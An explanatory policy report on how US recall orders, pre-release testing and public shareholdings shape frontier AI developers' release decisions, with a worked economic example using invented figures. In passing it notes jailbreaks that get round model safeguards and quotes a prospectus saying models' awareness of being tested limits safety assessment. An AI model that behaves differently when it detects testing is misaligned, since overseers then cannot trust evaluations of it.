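# Recall powers, pre-release checks and public shareholdings: how government control shapes frontier AI developers

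## Three ways a government can control a frontier AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known American examples. A government has three direct ways to influence what such a company puts on the market. It can order the company to withdraw a model already in use, have a model tested before release (with or without the power to block the release), or own part of the company. Other laws also affect developers, including liability rules and the state AI laws of New York, California and Illinois, but officials use these three methods to target a particular model or company. In 2026 the United States used or discussed all three.

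### What a frontier developer sells

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Any sufficiently powerful computer that holds the file can use it to answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. The leading American developers rarely hand over the file for their best models. They keep it on servers in data centres, which answer customers' requests over the internet, and charge a subscription or a usage fee. A model offered this way is called a hosted model. Anthropic's Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, is a typical example. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own chat site and programming tools, or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

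A company can turn off a hosted model for everyone at once, because every request passes through servers that the company or its cloud partners run. Anthropic did so on 12 June, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A developer can also repair a hosted model in place. Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic added a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones). Customers had nothing to install, whereas a carmaker with a faulty brake has to get each owner to bring the car to a garage.

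An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Prominent examples are Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Alibaba's Qwen models. The developer can take the file off its own website, but copies remain on machines it does not control and often cannot locate. It can't later add a filter to those copies or see what people do with them. A government therefore has its last fully effective chance to act on an open-weight model before the developer publishes the weights. If somebody steals the weights of a hosted model, the developer can't switch off the stolen copy either.

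American policy has so far left open-weight models alone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the White House's voluntary testing framework covers only closed models and explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. That same week, officials told companies they were considering extending it to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). An extension would still face a jurisdiction problem, because the framework depends on companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the discussions as telling Axios that "China doesn't care about that."

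Release also tends to happen in stages. A new model is usually first used inside the company, where staff test it and use it for their own programming and research. Some outside partners may get it next, and then the general public. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. A power that applies at public release does not cover a model at the internal stage, however capable it is. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, sees this as a real gap. She pointed out in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that insiders could misuse an unreleased model, or it could leak to an adversary. She proposes assessing the most capable models within each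 company at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, whether or not a launch is near. The June order happened to affect use inside the company too, because its ban on foreign nationals extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

### Recalls, checks, approvals and shares

A recall is a government order to withdraw or restrict a released model, whatever the order's legal basis. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the American order of June 2026 came in a letter from the Department of Commerce and was based on export controls, which limit what foreigners may receive. A recall can be partial or temporary. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies but kept the rest of the ban in place.

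The advantage of acting after release is that officials can use evidence from real use, such as attacks carried out with the model or a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards) that outsiders discovered. Whether officials must show any such evidence depends on the law they use. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The disadvantage for the developer is that it suddenly loses a product that already has paying customers. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, sources told Axios.

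A pre-release check is government or third-party testing of a model before release, with or without power to stop the release. The evidence consists of test results, such as how well the model finds flaws in software or how long its safeguards hold out against people trying to break them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Department of Commerce, does much of this work. The developer gives up some secrecy and staff time, and usually has to delay the release. Officials asked companies for models as close as possible to launch-ready, so the delay tends to come when the product could otherwise be earning money.

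If the developer must pass the check before it may release a model, the government has an approval power. The model then stays off sale until officials act, so a slow or understaffed office holds back safe models along with dangerous ones. With only a recall power, the same office would leave both on the market, because models stay on sale until officials act.

A voluntary check is formally much weaker than an approval power, but the difference is less clear in practice. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported on 1 July that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but the government had already shown, with a competitor's product, that it was prepared to take stronger action. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill for compulsory licensing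 as in effect a formal version of what the administration already does. That is too strong a description of the written rules, which leave the developer free to decline, but it may be a fair description of how the companies experience them.

A public stake is a shareholding in a company by a government or a public fund, with or without votes. Unlike the regulatory powers, it lets the government ask questions, and vote if its shares allow it, without proof of danger or an upcoming release. The government's influence depends on the terms of the shares. Non-voting shares bring in money but give no say over releases. Ordinary voting shares give a say in proportion to their number, so a holding of a few per cent gives little. A golden share is a small or nominal holding that carries a veto or other special rights, such as a right to block the sale of the company, and it can give the government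 far more influence than its price would suggest.

The loss to a company's other owners is easier to estimate for a public shareholding than for a recall or a pre-release check. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If a company of that value gave away 5 per cent of its shares, its existing owners would lose about $48 billion.

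| Power | When it acts | Who decides | What evidence it needs | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | After release, at any time | An agency with legal authority over the product | Signs of danger in use or a newly found weakness; some laws set no clear standard | Sales and customers' confidence, often at short notice |
| Pre-release check without power to stop release | Before release | The developer, once it has the testers' results | Test results | Early access, staff time, some secrecy, some delay |
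| Approval power | Before release | The regulator | Test results that meet the regulator's standard | Control of the launch date, and all sales until the model passes |
| Public stake | For as long as the government holds the shares | Whoever votes the shares, if they carry votes | None | Part of the company's value, and some control if the shares carry votes or a veto |

### Incentive effects

Governments will use any of these powers rarely compared with how often developers make decisions about testing, disclosure and launch dates. Most of a power's influence comes through its incentive effect, which is the change in a firm's behaviour because the power exists, even if nobody ever uses it. For example, drivers slow down for a speed camera, although it never photographs most of them. Some speed up again once they have passed it, which is also an incentive effect.

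Anthropic's behaviour after it got its models back shows how recall can influence a developer. The company maintained that the reported jailbreak revealed nothing that weaker models could not also do. It nevertheless accepted a stricter classifier that blocks more harmless requests, and it promised government testers expanded early access to major new models, engineers to work alongside them, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Bove read the promises as an attempt to settle security concerns in advance and avoid another interruption while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Some of this would have happened anyway, since Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years. But the prospect of a second recall now affects how the company prepares a launch, and will continue to do so even if none occurs.

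Pre-release checks began to affect developers before any statute required them. In early May 2026, while the White House was considering an order on vetting new models, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, so every major American developer was now covered, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). People at the top companies said they were cooperating with the White House's plans, which Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* attributed partly to a wish "to avoid more draconian steps." The same sources also said they wanted to get good tools to cyber defenders sooner. Anonymous insiders are unreliable sources on their own employers' motives, so it is hard to know how much of the cooperation came from fear.

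The example for public stakes is more speculative. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, among other things. A company that expects a government shareholder to treat it more gently has a reason to offer shares before anyone demands them. The stake also changes the government's incentives, because a government with a 5 per cent holding loses five cents of every dollar that a recall takes off the company's value. That loss may be trivial for a national treasury but still awkward for the official who has to sign the recall order.

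These powers are difficult to judge from their visible record, which includes recalls but not the launches that companies postponed or the awkward test results they kept to themselves for fear of a recall.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

US federal law does not require developers to get a model approved before release, and giving the government pre-release access remains voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for developers to give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a government-set threshold, but it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The government has ordered one recall, on 12 June, and lifted it on 30 June. Public shareholdings are still only being discussed. Trump spoke in June of "a partnership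 in this revolution", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea that leading AI companies give 5 per cent of their equity to a public fund, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. In the newest step, also voluntary, the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed an accord in September, would each hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Three serious bills on frontier AI are before Congress, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. As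 Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three would let the government block dangerous models, and MONITOR would also require approval before release. None is law, and one is still a discussion draft.

People who find this arrangement too weak, too strong or too improvised tend to favour one of four alternatives. The first is to check models before allowing their release. The second is to let developers release models when they like and have the government withdraw any that prove dangerous. The third is for the public to own shares in the companies, and the fourth is to leave the matter to companies, their customers and the courts. These views can be combined. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory testing and for a government power to block or reverse a deployment when outside assessors find the risks unacceptable.

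## How each power changes a developer's decision to release

A developer with a newly trained model has to decide when to stop testing it and start selling it. More testing may uncover a serious flaw, such as a jailbreak that would let criminals use the model against hospitals, but it also delays revenue. Recall powers, pre-release checks and public shareholdings all affect this decision. A small worked example with invented figures shows whether each power encourages a developer to release earlier or later, and how the powers interact.

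Releasing a model late costs a developer money, even while its older models go on selling. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue (The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026). The company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

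### Testing without any public control

Suppose that a developer can add t weeks of testing before it releases a model, and that each week of delay costs it an illustrative v = $50 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, so v is roughly 4 per cent of Anthropic's weekly revenue.

With no extra testing, the model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw. Testing lowers that chance according to the formula

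p(t) = 0.10·e^(−t/4)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Each week removes about 22 per cent of whatever risk is left, so the early weeks achieve the most. The chance of a flaw falls to 7.8 per cent after one week, 3.7 per cent after four, and 1 per cent after a little more than nine.

A flaw that gets through does $20 billion of harm, of which the developer bears only H = $1 billion, through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers. Its expected cost is v·t + p(t)·H, and it chooses t to minimize this. It should therefore keep testing only while another week reduces its expected loss by more than the $50 million that a week's delay costs. Testing reduces the expected loss at a rate of (0.10/4)·e^(−t/4)·H, which starts at 0.025 × $1 billion, or $25 million a week, and then falls. Since this is never more than half the cost of delay, the developer releases at once (t = 0).

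A developer that had to bear the full $20 billion would instead test for about 9.2 weeks. Testing would at first reduce its expected loss by $500 million a week, and the developer would stop once that reduction had fallen to $50 million a week. The example treats this as the best result for society because it assumes that a week's delay costs society as much as it costs the developer. That assumption is debatable. Customers who wait for a better model also lose something, which would make the ideal testing period shorter. If they buy from a competitor instead, society loses less than the developer does, and the ideal period is longer.

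The same calculation works for any loss. If L is the total loss the developer expects when its model has a flaw, it tests for t = 4·ln(0.025·L/v) weeks, where ln is the natural logarithm. If L is below $2 billion, it does not test at all.

Why would a company bear only a twentieth of the harm it causes? Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the standard answer. In his model a firm minimises

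x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

where x is spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm, y the firm's assets and q the chance that somebody sues. The firm takes too little care whenever q is less than one or the harm exceeds its assets. H in the example corresponds to q·min(h, y): a harm of $20 billion and a 5 per cent chance of having to pay for it would give $1 billion.

Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could pay for $20 billion of harm. At that scale the problem is mostly q, because victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used. Shavell expects people to have similar trouble tracing harm to their health back to its source. A much larger catastrophe would also exhaust the developer's assets, and insurance might not fill the gap. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate"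 may lack the capacity to cover such an event (reported in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### Adding a recall power

Now suppose that the government can recall flawed models, that a flaw leads to a recall with chance r = 0.5, and that a recall costs the developer R = $6 billion in lost sales and customers. The developer's expected loss from a flaw rises from $1 billion to $1 billion + 0.5 × $6 billion = $4 billion. Testing now initially saves it $100 million a week, twice the cost of delay, so it tests for about 2.8 weeks. This halves the chance of a flaw at release to 5 per cent, even before any recall.

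But the developer can also lower r. Officials can only recall a model for a flaw they know about, and much of the evidence is in the developer's own test records and usage logs. If the developer can cut r to 0.1 by disclosing less, its expected loss from a flaw drops to $1.6 billion. That is below the $2 billion threshold, so t falls back to zero. The developer's expected cost, including delay, falls from $339 million to $160 million, while the expected harm to society doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion. Keeping quiet is worth about $180 million to the developer on a single release. To remove the motive, a penalty for concealment would have to cost the developer more than that on average. Evidence from other industries is needed to tell whether real firms act on this motive.

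Mistaken recalls weaken the incentive to test too. Suppose officials also recall sound models 30 per cent of the time. Testing can then lower the developer's risk of recall only from 50 per cent to 30 per cent. Its effective loss from a flaw is $1 billion + 0.2 × $6 billion = $2.2 billion, and it tests for less than three days. A government that wants recalls to encourage testing needs developers to believe that a safer model is much less likely to be recalled. Anthropic's complaint in June that the government had given no specific details of its security concern matters for testing as well as for fairness, because a company that doesn't know what triggered a recall can't easily test for it.

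A loss of $6 billion is also rather mild, at well under 1 per cent of Anthropic's valuation in May 2026. If a recall instead took 5 per cent, or about $48 billion, off the value of such a company, the developer would test for 10.1 weeks, longer than the 9.2 weeks that are best for society. This assumes that r is back at 0.5 and that there are no mistaken recalls. So a recall power can make a developer too cautious, and the outcome depends heavily on how customers and investors react to a recall, which officials do not control. The larger loss also makes concealment more tempting. Cutting r to 0.1 would now save the developer about $290 million, although it would still test for more than four weeks.

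*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) analyses recall in a richer model. A product is either good or bad, and everybody shares a belief about how likely it is to be good. The firm pays for tests before release that move this belief up or down, and experience with the product continues to move it after release. The regulator commits in advance to withdraw the product once the belief falls to a certain threshold. Without regulation the firm earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so it releases immediately and never withdraws, as in the example.

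When there is a withdrawal threshold, a product released on weak evidence starts close to it, and a little bad news is enough to get the product withdrawn. Testing first lets the firm release the product further from the threshold and expect it to stay on the market longer. Henry and colleagues call this the postponement effect. They find that a firm whose product is near the threshold will always do some testing, however much the tests cost. This is more optimistic than the example, where a weak recall threat produced no testing. One reason is that they assume all test results are public, so the firm can't reduce its chance of a recall by withholding them. They consider this reasonable for drugs, because the law requires companies to disclose clinical trial results. It is a much stronger assumption for frontier AI in the United States, where giving the government early access is voluntary.

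### A compulsory check

If the voluntary 30-day access period in Trump's June executive order became a compulsory check, and testers reduced the risk as quickly as the developer could, the developer would have to wait about 4.3 weeks and the chance of a flaw would fall to 3.4 per cent. This is a better result than the $6 billion recall achieved, and it doesn't depend on the developer's fear of being caught.

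However, the check gives the developer no reason to test beyond day 30. At that point, another week of testing would cost $50 million. It would reduce expected harm to society by about $150 million but save the developer less than $8 million, so the developer releases. Adding the recall power would not change this, because that power alone would lead the developer to test for only 2.8 weeks, and it has already waited longer. The developer would test beyond day 30 only if the chance of a recall after a flaw exceeded about 81 per cent.

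An approval power with a pass mark rewards a developer for working faster, which a fixed 30-day wait does not. If the regulator refuses to approve the model until the chance of a flaw is down to 1 per cent, the developer faces a 9.2-week wait at the normal pace and will pay up to $50 million for every week it can save. It might hire more testers, or start building safeguards while the model is still in training. However, regulators cannot observe the chance of a flaw directly. They see only test scores, and a developer can spend its money on improving those instead of the model.

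Any single rule also applies equally to models that pose different risks. Shavell assumes that a regulator knows how dangerous firms are on average but not how dangerous each one is. The best uniform standard then suits the average firm but is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones. Suppose two models have the same chance of a flaw, but one could do $2 billion of harm and the other $38 billion. The average is still $20 billion, so the best single rule is still 9.2 weeks. But the less dangerous model needed no extra testing, so its developer loses $460 million to prevent $180 million of expected harm. The more dangerous model needed 11.8 weeks, so it goes on sale more than two weeks too early. The executive order's cyber threshold deals with part of this problem, although models above it can still differ a great deal.

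### A public stake

Suppose that the government holds 5 per cent of the developer's shares and has no votes. The other owners receive 95 per cent of the income and bear 95 per cent of the losses. A week's delay costs them $47.5 million instead of $50 million, and the initial benefit of testing falls from $25 million a week to $23.75 million. Both figures fall by 5 per cent, so the decision is still t = 0. The result holds for any values of v, H, r and R, because multiplying the whole expected cost by 0.95 doesn't change the t that minimises it. It assumes that managers maximise shareholder value and that the government treats the company as it did before. If managers expect a government shareholder to be more reluctant to order recalls, r falls and they test less.

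As a shareholder, the government loses $2.5 million for each week it delays a release and $300 million if it orders a $6 billion recall. A government that cared equally about everyone's money would already have counted the developer's full loss of $50 million a week when deciding how much testing to require, so its own $2.5 million share of that loss would not change its decision. The shares bias officials only if they care more about public revenue than about the same amount in private hands, which finance ministries probably do.

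The bias could help if the agency cared only about preventing harm. Such an agency would ignore the cost of delay and never finish testing. If it had to bear 5 per cent of that cost, it would stop after about 21 weeks, which is still more than twice the ideal period.

Votes can make the developer take account of harm to other people, but a small share of the votes achieves little. Suppose managers gave the government's concern about the full $20 billion a weight equal to its share of the votes. This is a generous assumption, because a small shareholder can lose every vote. At 5 per cent, managers would count a loss of $1.95 billion, just short of the $2 billion at which testing becomes worthwhile. At 10 per cent, they would test for about a week and a half.

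The terms of the shares matter more than their number. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, describes a share structure that separates income from control. The founders are to hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote and no economic rights. Class N shares, most of which belong to business partners, carry the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no votes. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. A government that bought 5 per cent of the ordinary shares would share in the profits, but it could not outvote the founders if they stayed united.

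A golden share with a veto over releases would give the government influence whatever its financial stake. The government could block a launch until 9.2 weeks had passed, which makes the veto an approval power based on company law. A veto can only delay a release, but a government with a majority of the votes could also order an early one, for example because its armed forces wanted the model.

The table compares the main cases. The last column is the cost of delay plus the expected harm to society, excluding what a recall costs the developer.

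| Case (all figures invented) | Developer's loss if there is a flaw | Extra testing | Chance of a flaw at release | Delay plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public power | $1 billion | None | 10% | $2.00 billion |
| Recall, r = 0.5 | $4 billion | 2.8 weeks | 5% | $1.14 billion |
| Recall, r = 0.1 after the developer discloses less | $1.6 billion | None | 10% | $2.00 billion |
| Compulsory 30-day check | $1 billion | 4.3 weeks | 3.4% | $0.90 billion |
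| Passive 5% stake | $1 billion, of which the government bears 5% | None | 10% | $2.00 billion |
| Developer bears all the harm | $20 billion | 9.2 weeks | 1% | $0.66 billion |

### When economists favour each power

The theory behind these calculations comes from economists' work on accidents, drugs and mergers. Much of it compares regulation with liability, the duty to pay for harm. Liability and recalls both take effect after release, but a recall also ends the firm's sales.

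*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. If the firm knows more, that favours liability, because the firm can adjust its care to the danger. A firm that could escape paying should face rules in advance. Frontier AI developers usually know their own models best, which counts against a uniform check, but the difficulty of tracing harm and the possible size of a catastrophe count in favour of one. Shavell's formal model also allows for a regulator that knows something firms do not. An intelligence agency, for example, could know which foreign groups are looking for a particular capability, which would strengthen the argument for checks.

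In that model, it is often best to use both liability and regulation. When liability is weaker than it should be but still has some force, the regulator should set a lower standard than it would without liability. Firms with unusually dangerous products will go beyond the standard because they fear liability, and firms with safe products will waste less time. The invented 30-day check combined with a $6 billion recall is an example of using both. If liability is very weak, it adds nothing, and the government should rely on regulation alone.

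Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion for negligence, under which a firm pays only if it was careless. When firms face uncertainty, for instance about how much care a court will demand, negligence alone leads them to take the wrong amount of care. A safety standard can correct this, and it should again be lower than a standard used alone. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later showed that the argument needs one additional premise, which they describe as mild. The result seems relevant to AI because courts have had little opportunity to decide how much testing of a frontier model is enough.

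Both approaches address how to make firms careful enough. Henry and colleagues also worry that a firm may give up on a useful product. They compare liability with what they call authorisation, in which a regulator controls both approval and later withdrawal while the firm decides how long to keep paying for tests. Which works better depends on how much a good product benefits the rest of society beyond what the firm earns. If there is no such benefit, making the firm pay for all harm produces the ideal result without any approval process. If the benefit is small, liability alone still does better than authorisation alone. If it is large, as with a vaccine, authorisation does better, and the regulator should approve on less evidence than would otherwise be ideal. The law should also protect the firm from lawsuits in this case so that it doesn't abandon its research.

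If good models bring society far more than their developers earn, the theory recommends an approval power, but a lenient one, which is awkward for people who want strict approval of AI models because AI is so important. Lenient here means below the ideal threshold for the product, and that ideal threshold could be very high for a model capable of enormous harm. The conclusion also depends on harm building up while the product is on the market and stopping when the regulator withdraws it. That may be roughly true of a hosted model that gives bad medical advice, but it is false for an open-weight model, or for a hosted model that has already helped somebody build a biological weapon.

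*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) models an activity that reveals important information about its effects only after it has begun, when reversing it is costly. The paper works out when a regulator should promise never to reopen its decision. Releasing a hosted model is relatively easy to reverse, so there is a good case for releasing it and watching what happens. An open-weight release is very hard to reverse, so a later review can achieve little once the model is public.

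### What the example leaves out

The example is unfair to recalls in one important way. It treats a recall purely as a punishment, although the main purpose of withdrawing a dangerous model is to stop the harm. Suppose that a recall prevents half of the harm from a flaw. With r = 0.5, the expected harm from each flaw drops from $20 billion to $15 billion, and the total in the last column of the table falls from $1.14 billion to $0.89 billion, level with the compulsory check. (Customers who lose a product they rely on would add something to that.)

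It is also too optimistic about testing, because it assumes that testers will find almost any flaw given enough weeks. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says in its prospectus that some capabilities may be discovered only after deployment, and that models' awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If testing could never find half of the flaws, the ideal testing period would fall from 9.2 weeks to 6.4, and the chance of a flaw at release would still be 6 per cent. The $6 billion recall threat would no longer lead to any extra testing. But recall would become more valuable for limiting damage, because more of the dangerous models would reach the public.

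The officials in the example are also unrealistic, because they follow fixed rules and have no careers to protect. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whose decisions other people will later judge with the benefit of hindsight. Such a regulator limits or delays approval even when it isn't waiting for new information. A compulsory 30-day check might therefore last much longer if officials could extend it. The paper also lets firms choose which evidence they report, so an approval power has its own disclosure problem.

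The developer in the example also has no competitors. Competition would change v, because a developer that delays by a week may permanently lose customers to a rival that releases first. The example has only one launch date, although real releases happen in stages. A developer could use a model internally to write code for the whole 9.2 weeks before its public release.

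## The case for checking models before release

Supporters of pre-release checks argue that a recall often comes too late. If criminals use a new model to break into a hospital's computers, the government can have the developer switch the model off, but that does not recover the stolen records. If somebody has learned from the model how to make a virus more contagious, a recall does not help, because that person no longer needs the model. In the worked example above, a recall has to prevent just under half of the harm from a flaw to do as well as a compulsory 30-day check. When the harm happens before officials can react, a recall prevents none of it. The threat of a recall still makes the developer test for 2.8 weeks, but delay and expected harm then total $1.14 billion, compared with $0.90 billion with the check.

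A model also spreads faster than most products. Every customer of a hosted model can use it within hours of launch, so a flaw reaches them all at about the same time. Testing is least disruptive before anyone depends on the model. Until launch, the developer can retrain it, add a filter or hold it back without taking away anything people already use. A few months later, banks and hospitals may have built software around it. Officials then have to weigh the model's danger against the disruption of withdrawing it, and they may leave a model on the market that they would not have approved for release.

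Amodei is the best-known supporter of compulsory checks, which his own company, Anthropic, would have to pass. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he published in June 2026, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He wants rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. This is a change from 2023 and 2024, when he thought any detailed law would probably miss the real risks because nobody knew what form they would take. Anthropic therefore backed laws that only made developers disclose their safety procedures. He says Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, settled the matter. He expects biological risks to follow, and thinks the worst of them may be harder to manage than cyberattacks because attackers have such an advantage over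 defenders. If he is right, the case for checking models before release is stronger for biology than for cybersecurity, where defenders can patch a flaw once they know about it.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went beyond tests and argued that companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build and test a model, and on whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

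Amodei has allies on the general principle. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies asked the leaders of the Senate for compulsory independent audits and for binding standards written by the government instead of the companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published their letter (ARI, 2026). His specific proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Some suspicion is reasonable, since a large developer can absorb the cost of a check more easily than a small one. Anthropic would also gain from a settled procedure, having just lost two models for over two weeks to a government that followed none. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but the details of each design matter a good deal.

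### The voluntary check in the June 2026 order

The White House order of 2 June describes a three-step check. A developer first asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides this using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities, after consulting other officials. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. Finally, the developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

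The 30 days run before the release to trusted partners, not the public release (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026), so the public may wait much longer than a month. For supporters of checks, this delay is part of the purpose, because defenders can use the extra weeks to repair weak systems even if the testers find nothing wrong with the model.

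An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. In the worked example, the chance of a serious flaw at release is about 6 per cent after 14 days of testing, 3.4 per cent after 30 and 0.4 per cent after 90. But 90 days is more than three weeks longer than the ideal period in that example, so the shorter limit was not simply a concession to industry.

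The order rules out compulsory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a statute to introduce it anyway, and that the courts would quickly have stopped an attempt to do so without one. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce, so it gives no appeal to a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model.

Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details. They finished roughly on time but published nothing. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but would not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House went through it with companies in staff-level meetings. Only participants would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the tests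 and the threshold but not the framework itself. Asked about this, an official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers.

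Outsiders know about the framework only from leaks. Mitchell reports that it covers only closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, and that it clearly defines neither term. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, with no single office in charge. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it.

Secrecy is useful because a published list of dangerous cyber skills would help attackers and show developers what to train for. But the law firm Ropes & Gray notes that a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered, and that the public has no chance to comment on the criteria. The firm adds that foreign developers may hesitate to hand their models to an American intelligence agency. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge for the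 sake of openness. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller developers fear customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models from the few companies taking part.

### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's experience in June suggests that a voluntary check can bind a developer almost as firmly as a compulsory one. The company had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and meant to release the model widely on 26 June, but the government asked it to start smaller. OpenAI instead launched a limited preview for a few trusted partners and told the government who they were. Altman wrote to users with the "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a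 broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes these events and concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only.

On 26 June the August framework did not yet exist, so OpenAI had no agreed threshold, review period or standard to meet, but it still waited 12 days. Two weeks earlier the government had forced Anthropic's best models off the market, which the think tank, which leans Democratic, reads as an implicit threat to every other developer. Critics on the right described the arrangement in much the same way at the time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto preapproval regime and said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it "de facto licensing"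 in comments to Nolan.

One case can't show how much of OpenAI's caution came from fear. The company may also have wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer, or to avoid blame if it ignored a warning and somebody then misused the model. Sobhan quotes Altman as saying only that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", but a company that has to wait for a go-ahead is in practice asking permission.

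OpenAI already faced a delay without a published standard, a deadline or a court to turn to. This somewhat helps supporters of a statutory check, because it weakens the claim that a law would introduce government permission into a market that lacked it. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use such a system to favour friends, for example by approving one company's model and holding back a competitor's. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Thierer objects to licensing itself, so a better procedure would not satisfy him.

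### Designs for a compulsory check

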